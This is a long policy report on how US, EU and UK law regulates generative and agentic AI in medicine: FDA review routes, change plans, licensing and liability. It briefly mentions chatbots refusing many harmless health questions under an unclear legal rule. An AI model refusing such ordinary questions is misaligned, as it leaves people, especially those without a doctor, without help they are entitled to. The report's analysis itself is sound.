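A maker whose software counts as a medical device has three main routes to the US market. The usual route for moderate-risk products is to show substantial equivalence to one already on sale. If no similar product exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices need full approval based on their own evidence. On each route, the maker states an intended use, tests a finished version and sells it.

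This works when engineers can list the inputs and specify the correct output for each. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, reports that the FDA finds generative AI harder to oversee because it accepts open-ended inputs, performs several subtasks and can respond differently to similar prompts. Changes to the model, prompt, search method or guardrails can also alter its behavior after approval.

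The FDA has authorized few products that use generative AI. MedTech Dive writes that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, an LLM-based product, on December 23, 2025. Both accounts may be correct, since a cleared product isn't necessarily on sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician. UpDoc is therefore close to a workflow-limited system, and the FDA could clear it in the ordinary way, by comparing it with an existing device.

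Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* identifies two other generative products with "breakthrough" status, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status speeds up development and review but doesn't allow the products to be sold. Both draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review.

### How pre-agreed change plans work

Makers of AI devices can ask the FDA to approve some future changes along with the original product by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one, what result each must achieve, and the risks. After authorization, the maker can make a listed change without a new submission if the change passes the agreed tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first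 such plans to 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them.

The refill supplier might plan to retrain its letter-reading model twice a year. Its plan could require testing each new version on 1,000 hospital letters not used in training, and forbid release if it misreads more doses than the old one. The supplier could then retrain the model without further permission. But letting the software lower a patient's dose would change its intended use, so the supplier would have to return to the FDA.

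The maker has to know in advance what will change, and with generative AI it often doesn't. If the maker rents its model from another company, that company may replace the model without explaining what is different. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. In 2024, it also asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. Such a test could quickly reveal a broad loss of accuracy, but it would miss a change that affects only a kind of letter the test set doesn't include.

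In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies a related gap in the FDA's quality rules. Makers must verify a released device again when they change its design, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. For example, a clinic might start receiving letters in a new format, and the same model might read them less accurately.

Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The bill would also specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal office for health information technology oversees. The draft is open for public comment until December 1.

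### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, is the agency's fullest discussion of these problems. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, and the FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency proposes no policy change and leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

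The paper organizes risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Lenz lists its four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output.

Innolitics reproduces the FDA's examples, in which software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, though it only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. Autonomous actions of the same kind can therefore differ in risk, and the FDA doesn't treat all information as safe.

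Like the AMA's billing categories, the first axis mostly measures clinician approval and ignores who chooses the steps.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, an established standard for device risk that combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to harm someone, but how much more likely depends on how good the oversight was. Removing reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors more than triples the number that reach patients, while removing reviewers who catch 30 percent raises it by less than half. The FDA's grid can't show this difference unless somebody measures the catch rate.

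Software can also move along the first axis during a conversation. A chatbot might tell the patient that blood pressure drugs can cause dizziness, then mention that doctors sometimes lower the dose, and finally tell her to take half a tablet tomorrow. Hall Render reports that the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice less directive. A maker would therefore have to test whole conversations, not just single answers.

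### An examination for software

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment for generative AI, similar to the way doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing bodies don't test a doctor on every patient she might meet. They examine a sample of her knowledge and skills and watch her practice under supervision before letting her work. According to the FDA, the assessment for AI would combine laboratory-style benchmarking with clinical confirmation before a device reaches patients. It would cover the finished product, not just the model inside it.

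Innolitics lists ten elements of the benchmarking, which fall into four groups:

- Three safety tests examine whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its task when users try to push it out, and admits uncertainty. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.
- Four tests of clinical proficiency cover medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
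- Two tests of generalizability compare results across repeated runs and reworded inputs, and across groups of patients, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy.
- One test for agents covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action.

The repeated runs would measure consistency, which average accuracy leaves out, but the FDA hasn't said how consistent a device would have to be.

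The paper describes five methods of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigor. A maker could run the device on old patient records, or use shadow deployment, in which the device handles live cases without affecting care. It could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, or run a prospective study. A low-risk device might need only the first or second method, and the FDA accepts that not every device would need a prospective study.

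Many of these outputs have no single right answer, so the FDA also needs a standard of comparison. Digital Health Insights quotes the paper as suggesting a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". The agency might also compare the device alone with the clinician and device working together. The choice could affect which products pass. Physicians with CORA scored lower than CORA alone, so CORA would look weaker if the team were tested.

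The FDA would allow another LLM to grade the answers if the grader is independent of both the device maker and the model developer. This would make it practical to score thousands of conversations. But an independently owned grader may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades, as the South Korean cancer study suggested. Having people check a sample of the grades would reduce this problem.

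### How much to learn after release

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the maker monitored it more closely afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for falling performance. It could also run the original device's tests on a modified version, which would give the FDA a baseline for judging changes. Hall Render notes that the agency also asks about using AI "supervisory agents" for this work, though these would need testing themselves.

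Innolitics strongly favors more monitoring after release and less testing before it. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The point about monitoring is sound, but Innolitics also writes that the change would save its clients money. Patients would bear the risk of any failure that a study could have found before release.

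Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. The agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept one.

Commentators disagree about whether the FDA could adopt the whole approach under current law. Lenz thinks that its pre-release testing fits existing processes but that its monitoring may require new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require new legislation.

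Formal policy may take a long time. Mondaq reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

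The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers as well as hospitals and employers, gives the most detailed business position in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two axes to plan safety measures and evidence, but objects to using them as a new classification system. It argues that existing law should continue to determine a device's legal class and route to market.

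The Chamber's practical concern is that the FDA could place nearly identical products on different sides of a regulatory cutoff and burden one far more heavily. Makers would then base their designs on the cutoff instead of the risk. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually.

This concern is reasonable, but the existing decision-support exclusion already creates such a line. The refill supplier needs no FDA review if a doctor can check the recommendation, but may need a full submission if she can't. Gradually rising requirements would be more useful if they also reduced that jump, but the Chamber asks the FDA to apply the statutory exclusions first and use the grid only for products they don't cover.

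The Chamber also rejects the idea that software is riskier simply because a patient uses it. The FDA is considering such a distinction because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is right. The Chamber would instead assess risk by how an output leads to action. A doctor reviews the information a tool gathers for a later appointment, but a patient told to change medication immediately may do so without consulting one. Both approaches would treat a chatbot that tells a patient to halve her tablets tonight as higher risk. They differ on the appointment tool, and there the Chamber's approach seems better because the doctor still has a chance to catch errors.

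The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies human-like general ability. It would test each defined task, such as gathering information or recognizing when to call for help, and report where the system is unreliable. Many of the FDA's ten elements already test particular tasks, so part of this dispute is about wording, and the rest is about what a good score proves. A doctor who passes her exams can usually handle an unfamiliar case sensibly, but a model that passes the same tests may fail on a case that a student would find easy. Task-by-task results don't imply that a system can handle such cases, but this kind of testing is of little use for an agent whose tasks nobody can list.

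In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that health care provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for faults in the model, but less so when a hospital connects the software to an outdated medication list that the maker may never see.

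The AMA wants risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. According to Kallur, the governance framework it published in October 2026 argues that responsibility should depend on how much authority and control each party has, what it knows about the risks and how well it can prevent harm. Under that principle, the refill supplier would be responsible for a model that misreads doses, and the clinic for an outdated medication list. A doctor who receives only a finished draft, with no access to the letter behind it, would have little responsibility.

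Some of these differences predate the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### What US law leaves open for agents

In its paper, the FDA asks whether agents need extra oversight and how a system's autonomy, use of tools and chains of related actions should affect the results it must achieve. The paper proposes no separate rules for agents. Hall Render notes that some agents that coordinate care, write notes or contact patients may not be devices, but an agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action could be one.

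Covington notes that the paper doesn't help a maker decide whether its product is a device, specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or connect the grid to the three existing risk classes for devices.

An open-ended agent makes the first gap much harder to close because the law sorts software by the functions its maker intends, but an agent may choose among functions while it runs. If asked to "handle this renewal request safely", it might book a blood test, which is administrative, then advise the doctor, warn her about a dangerous result and send an order to the pharmacy. Within a few minutes it would have acted as all four versions in the table above.

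The maker could have the whole agent reviewed at the level of its riskiest possible action, or it could withhold the tools for the riskier actions, so that the agent can book and advise but can't place orders. The second option is much cheaper, so current law pushes makers to restrict what their agents can do, even before anyone has decided how to regulate the agents themselves. But it gives makers little reason to fix the sequence of steps.

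### The European Union: class by class

The EU regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the medical device rules don't cover ordinary scheduling and billing tools. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies medical software by the decisions it informs. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess products in Class IIa or higher before they are sold.

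| Version of the refill software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Not a device | Not a device |
| Checkable recommendation | Outside FDA review | Class IIa or higher |
| Urgent alert | Device | Probably Class IIb or III |
| Acting alone | Device | Depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause |

The main difference, in the second row, is that EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a doctor can check, so a maker can't avoid an outside assessment by adding a doctor's approval. This gives makers less reason to use the doctor's signature as a substitute for testing. The assessment may also delay a modest tool's arrival in European clinics, or keep it out altogether if it costs more than the maker expects to earn.

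Rule 11 also makes little distinction between advising and acting. It covers "information" used to take decisions, which suggests that someone else takes them. Rule 22 of the same regulation deals with autonomy more directly. It puts treatment devices in Class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. An automated insulin pump could fall under this rule even though its behavior is highly predictable.

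The regulation also requires makers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. A fixed rule that compares potassium with a limit can easily meet the repeatability requirement. It is unclear whether an LLM that words its answers differently each time also meets it, because the regulation doesn't specify whether repeatability means identical text or the same clinical result.

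### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most AI software in Class IIa or above is therefore high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

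Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each medical output. A doctor who monitors a renewal service, reviews samples and can switch the service off might meet the article's requirements, if this oversight is effective for the risk involved. Article 14 sensibly mentions automation bias, but awareness alone may do little to prevent it, since planted errors in the study by Qazi and colleagues misled even physicians trained in AI.

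The act has a provision for changes that is similar to the FDA's plans. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. A maker that rents its model faces the same difficulty as in the US, because it may not know what will change.

These duties don't yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists separately. That list includes emergency triage of patients, so a triage tool may face the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation applies to medical software in the meantime.

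In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising device law. The proposal would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the act's high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. Supporters see the move as a way to avoid two overlapping assessments, but the duty of human oversight could become weaker or arrive later, depending on what the Commission puts in its place. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, and the new version could place some software in a lower risk class.

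Neither law settles how a notified body should assess an open-ended agent, whose steps vary from patient to patient, or how quickly a person must be able to intervene. Timing matters because a stop button that halts a long chain of actions can't recall a prescription the pharmacy has already dispensed.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI in Great Britain under general device regulations from 2002. These follow an older European system, which leaves much stand-alone software in Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes that require outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

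Software that isn't regulated as a medical device in the US may still be treated as one in Britain. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and take notes, NHS England says that software is likely to be a medical device if it uses generative AI to summarize the visit. Innolitics thinks a scribe may not be one in the US. The British view has some logic because a wrong summary can mislead the next doctor. However, Class I status alone doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested the scribe's accuracy.

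The MHRA has also run a testing program, the AI Airlock, since 2024. Selected companies work with the regulator to figure out how to assess products that don't suit existing methods. Unlike Utah's pilots, the program is meant to develop ways of producing evidence, and taking part doesn't count as approval. In 2025, the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework.

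The 2002 regulations have no category for agents, and whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states. A company that describes an agent as an administrative assistant could therefore argue that it isn't a device, even if the agent can search a patient's chart and tell a receptionist which requests can wait. The MHRA would have to decide whether the company's description or the agent's likely behavior determines its purpose.

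## Who may practise medicine, and who is liable for harm?

Even if the FDA authorizes a product, state law may forbid it to diagnose or prescribe. The FDA decides which devices companies may sell, while each US state decides who may practice medicine. States define medical practice differently, but they generally allow only licensed people to diagnose disease, treat it and prescribe drugs. A company whose software prescribes by itself could therefore be accused of unlicensed practice even if the software is accurate, which is why Utah's pilots needed a state waiver.

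Older autonomous devices fit this system fairly well. A licensed professional usually orders the eye screening or prescribes the insulin pump, so the law can treat the software as their tool.

Fixed steps may make it easier to fit clinical AI within licensing law, although the law doesn't depend on who chooses the steps. Doctors already delegate routine decisions through standing orders, such as the UCSF refill rules, which specify exactly what staff may do. A workflow that follows written rules resembles a standing order because a doctor can read and approve the rules in advance. She can't do the same for an open-ended agent, since nobody knows beforehand what it will decide. But standing orders delegate work to people, and it is unsettled how far a doctor may delegate the same decisions to software.

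### Can software hold a license?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) announced a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents this as a clarification of the technology's boundaries. However, the AMA doesn't issue licences, and a state legislature could create a new kind of licence for software. The legislature would have to decide what discipline means for a program, which can be switched off but has no career that discipline could threaten.

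The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state bodies that license and discipline doctors, stated in its 2024 guidance that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI", according to JD Supra. The FSMB wants boards to look more closely at tools that come closer to practicing medicine, with administrative software at the low end of the risk scale and clinical decision support at the high end. Law360 reports that the doctor remains responsible even if a hospital or another employer supplies the AI. In the same guidance, the FSMB expects AI to replace up to 80 percent of physicians' current tasks, so doctors could be responsible for a lot of work they didn't do.

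Medical boards mainly regulate licensed people, but they are starting to test whether their authority extends to software. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in a case involving an AI chatbot. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls this the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The complaint is only an accusation, so it doesn't yet establish that a chatbot can practise medicine unlawfully.

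### What the states require

State legislatures have written many narrow rules on medical AI instead of one general law. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites a count by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, which found that 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026. Governors had signed 108 of them by mid-October. The measures cover AI in general, but human oversight of AI in health care was among the most common subjects.

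The table compares four laws from 2024 and 2025 with a New York bill that was before the legislature in 2026.

| Subject | Law or bill | Main rule | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may help them with paperwork and some supporting tasks | In force since August 2025 |
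| Insurance denials | California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | A physician or other qualified professional must make any denial based on medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
| Disclosure | California, Assembly Bill 3030 | Clinics must label AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | In force since January 2025 |
| Diagnosis | Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about it | In force since September 2025 |
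| Chatbots | New York, Senate Bill 7263 | A chatbot's owner is liable for damages if it gives advice that only a licensed professional may give | Lapses with the legislative session unless enacted |

KFF counts at least five other states that followed Illinois in 2026 by restricting AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide the therapy. Most of these laws are already in force, and those of Rhode Island and California take effect in January 2027. The laws restrict the function itself, so they would prohibit even a chatbot that gave excellent therapy. This protects patients while the evidence is poor, but it makes better evidence harder to collect because nobody can lawfully offer the service in those states.

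The California insurance law lets software approve a request by itself, but only a person may refuse one on medical grounds. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can delay a patient's treatment.

According to KFF, eight states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to rely "solely" on AI when they deny or reduce coverage. Laws with that wording still allow a reviewer to accept nearly every denial the software suggests. TechTarget reports that the AMA wants regular audits of such tools, including after significant changes to a model or to clinical guidelines. An audit would be more useful if it also recorded how long reviewers spent on each denial and how often they disagreed with the software.

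California's disclosure law lets a clinic omit the label if a professional reviews the message first. As with the FDA's exclusion for decision support, a human check removes a legal duty, and nobody has to show that the check catches mistakes.

New York's bill goes further than a disclosure rule, because a chatbot's owner could be liable even after telling users that they are talking to a machine. General information is hard to separate from medical advice. According to a poll in KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), 27 percent of US adults had used AI for questions about physical health, mostly to look up symptoms or general information. If the rule were unclear, companies might make their chatbots refuse many harmless questions, which would matter most to people who have no doctor to ask.

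California has also enacted a law requiring health facilities to let clinicians exercise independent judgment when using clinical AI. This addresses pressure from employers, which the other laws mostly do not cover, and a doctor's review adds little if her employer expects her to agree with the AI.

### Federal bills

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, would let AI qualify under federal law as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill wouldn't override state licensing, so a state that did nothing would keep its ban on AI prescribing. The bill's sponsor, Representative David Schweikert, introduced a similar bill in 2023 that never became law. This one will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

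The Trump administration has urged Congress to adopt a national AI framework that would override state laws the administration considers too burdensome. KFF thinks a broad override is less likely now that Democrats will control Congress from January, and reports that some Democrats want to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI output.

### Negligence and product liability

Licensing determines who may act, while liability law determines who pays after an injury. An injured patient can usually sue on two grounds.

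To prove negligence, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused her injury. The standard for a doctor is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation, and both sides call experts to argue about what that is. Clinics are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and can also be negligent themselves, for example by buying software without checking that it works with their records.

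In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the product was defective because it was badly designed, that particular item was badly made, or it lacked a necessary warning. In principle she doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless, though in practice many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

US courts have often hesitated to call software a product because it can look more like information or a service. Several recent lawsuits could have helped settle the question. Families alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises, and they challenged the chatbots' design, including the lack of escalation procedures and age checks. Holland & Knight reports that five of these cases were settled in January 2026, and settlements create no precedent. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts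 software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

A product's FDA status also affects its maker's liability. Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have gone through full FDA approval, but generally not lawsuits over devices the agency cleared by comparison with an existing product. Decision support that the FDA never reviews lacks this protection. Its maker saves the cost of a submission but takes on more legal risk, unless it can pass that risk to the doctor.

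### One injury under three arrangements

In the earlier example, a hospital halved a patient's lisinopril dose to 10 mg, but nobody updated the clinic's medication list. Suppose she receives 20 mg tablets, takes them, faints and breaks her hip. However the mistake happened, she would have to prove that the extra dose caused her fall. A jury might also partly blame the hospital for not making sure the clinic had recorded the change, or the patient for not mentioning it.

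Suppose first that a doctor approved the wrong draft. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice and the clinic as the doctor's employer. If the approval screen showed the hospital letter, the case against the doctor would be strong. If the screen hid the letter, the doctor would have a better defense, but the clinic might be negligent for using such a screen. The patient could also sue the software's maker for a defective product, and the maker would probably reply that the doctor made the decision.

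That defense has worked at least once. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, partly because patients don't sign these agreements. No settled rule specifies how much time and information a doctor must have before her approval counts as an independent decision.

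Suppose the clinic lets a fixed workflow send routine renewals without approval, and a bad rule tells it to follow the medication list whenever a letter disagrees with the list. A patient injured by this rule could sue the clinic for adopting it, the medical director who approved it, and the maker for a defective design. She could easily point to a safer design, since the program could have sent every disagreement to a person. The log would show which rule caused her injury and which other patients it affected. Predictable software therefore makes fault easier to prove, and its maker may face many similar claims at once. If the clinic wrote the rule, the claim against the maker would be much weaker.

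Courts have not yet decided whether a renewal like this one is a product or medical care that the clinic provided through a machine. It is also unclear whether a doctor is liable for a prescription she never saw if her name is on the order and she approved the protocol months earlier. The patient's lawyer could also argue that the clinic broke the licensing law, and in many states such a violation would help to prove negligence.

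In the last arrangement, an open-ended agent reads the hospital letter, wrongly treats it as out of date, and orders 20 mg by itself. The patient can't sue the agent, which has no legal standing and no money. She could sue the clinic that gave it the power to prescribe, the company that built it, and perhaps the supplier of the underlying model. Employers are liable for their employees' mistakes, but courts haven't established that this principle covers an AI agent.

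Proving the fault would also be harder. If experts ran the same case again, the agent might order the right dose, and they couldn't trace the error to a line of code. The maker could argue that an agent with a very low error rate isn't defective just because it made one mistake. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful doctor, with other agents or with the care the patient would otherwise have received.

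The patient might do better to argue that a safer design would have prevented the agent from sending orders, or required approval for them. If courts accepted this argument, liability law would give clinics a reason to restrict agents, even where an agent made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama case is a counterexample from medicine. Hilbert also names problems that apply to all three arrangements, such as dividing responsibility among several companies and proving fault inside a model that nobody can fully inspect.

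### Blame for following the AI and for ignoring it

Doctors complain that they can be blamed whether they follow the software's advice or reject it. If a doctor follows wrong advice, the patient's lawyer can ask why she trusted a machine over the letter in the chart. If she rejects correct advice, the lawyer can show the jury the correct answer on her screen. The jury never hears about the many times she was right to overrule the software, because those patients weren't harmed and didn't sue.

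A doctor who disagrees with a clinical AI isn't liable just because her choice turned out badly, only if it was unreasonable given what she knew. She faces the same legal risk when she disagrees with a specialist or a laboratory report, and she can protect herself by writing down her reason.

But someone who reviews 50 drafts a day can't write a careful justification for each, and the software permanently records every disagreement. The worry also affects how doctors see their tools, as when Mayo Clinic physicians asked about their responsibility for red marks. A doctor who fears that the record will be used against her may feel safer accepting the software's advice, which would make her a worse check on it.

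### What the AMA proposed in late 2026

On November 9, 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates, which sets AMA policy, voted to seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy also places liability for a defective clinical AI product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the physician.

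Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants protection for physicians who used a product as intended and whose patients were injured anyway. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted.

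The policy followed a broader liability framework from October 29. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, describes the framework as dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and as targeting vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover the other's legal losses, so if a patient won a case against the maker of the refill software, the clinic might still have to pay.

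The AMA's argument is strongest where a doctor can't check the facts. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which is essentially the problem with the lisinopril draft. The requirement to disclose performance data would also help doctors and hospitals choose products, however liability is assigned.

Protecting doctors who reject AI advice is riskier. Suppose the software correctly warns that a patient's potassium is 5.9, and a doctor dismisses the warning without reading it. The software wasn't defective, so its maker would owe nothing. If the new law also protected the doctor, the injured patient might have nobody to sue. Under a better law, rejecting AI advice wouldn't be negligent in itself, but courts could still ask whether the doctor had a sensible reason.

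A patient might also get nothing when a doctor follows an AI's advice. An AI that is wrong in one case out of eight, as CORA was, isn't necessarily defective if its maker disclosed the error rate, and a doctor who used it as intended would be protected from liability. No-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without deciding who was to blame, could cover both situations, but it would weaken the pressure that lawsuits put on careless doctors and makers.

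The AMA will lobby for these positions, but they don't change the law by themselves. Doctors benefit from them, while the companies that would pay have reasons to resist. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally agree with doctors that developers and vendors should monitor their systems' performance. The device makers' association AdvaMed wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

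On November 12, the AMA and the FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. AMA's *AI and the Practice of Medicine* describes the report as examining physicians' responsibility for patient care. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* lists the report's priorities as modernizing oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (cfelixcpa, 2026). The proceedings don't bind medical boards. In early October, the FSMB also convened a workgroup to start writing recommendations for boards. These could have more practical effect, because boards decide which doctors to discipline. If the recommendations kept the 2024 position that the physician is ultimately responsible, a doctor could be protected from a lawsuit and still face discipline over the same prescription.

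### Approval as a way to place blame

Critics suspect that approval steps exist as much to make somebody legally liable as to catch errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the approver's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

The maker's incentives support the suspicion. In the earlier illustration, software produced 100 wrong drafts and reviewers caught 70 of them. If the maker's contract works as it did in Alabama, the doctors' review prevents 70 injuries, and their approval moves liability for the other 30 away from the maker. If the reviewers caught only 10 errors, approval would move liability for the other 90. Because the maker is protected either way, it has little financial reason to find out how well the review works or to pay for a screen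 that makes errors easier to see.

Holding a doctor liable has some value of its own. A doctor who may be sued has a reason to read carefully, and a patient who sues her can rely on well-established malpractice law and usually on an insurer able to pay. Without a doctor to sue, the patient may have to prove a defect in software that no court has ruled on.

But the threat of a lawsuit can make a doctor more careful only if she has the information, time and authority to check the draft properly. A hospital that provides these and measures how many errors its reviewers catch is using their approval as a safety check. If it allows ten seconds per draft and never measures how many errors they catch, the doctor's signature mainly protects the software's maker, and she would be right to refuse to sign.

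## What evidence would justify giving a system more autonomy?

Before a clinic stops requiring a doctor to approve the system's output, it needs evidence that its patients would come to less harm without that step, counting harm from waiting as well as from mistakes. High scores on old cases can't show this. The evidence has to come from the same task and similar patients, under gradually lighter supervision, and much of it loses its value when the software changes.

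### The AMA's four questions

On October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI that ties a system's authority to its results. Kallur summarizes it as four questions for health care providers:

- What clinical function does the AI perform? The provider defines the task, the intended use, the patients and the setting.
- What shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails? The provider examines performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with its patients and remaining uncertainty, and looks harder where a failure would do more damage.
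- What may the AI do, and under what conditions? The provider sets the permitted actions and the oversight they need.
- Who is responsible? The answer depends on what each party controls, knows and can prevent.

The AMA recommends frequently revisiting the questions about evidence and authority, so a system can lose permissions as well as gain them. The refill software, for example, might have permission to renew a lisinopril prescription for 90 days at the same dose if the patient's recent blood tests are normal. Permission to lower a dose would require separate evidence.

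The framework is hard to reconcile with other AMA positions. When the AMA announced new policies in June, it described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in March proposed model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. If software may never make such decisions, evidence cannot justify letting it make them.

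Abu Dhabi's health regulator has adopted a similar principle. According to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026), its AI Clinician Framework assesses competence separately for each clinical activity, demands stronger evidence for a wider scope and requires physician oversight at every level. Later standards will set the thresholds. The AMA's questions likewise let the provider decide how much evidence is enough.

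### Five stages of supervision

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the Clinical Harness, treat autonomy as a permission that the hospital can revoke. Before a system moves to its next stage, they would require acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to roll back the change and a record of unresolved risks. Their plan keeps clinicians in control throughout. A path toward independent action would need two more stages, one with sampled review and one with action within limits.

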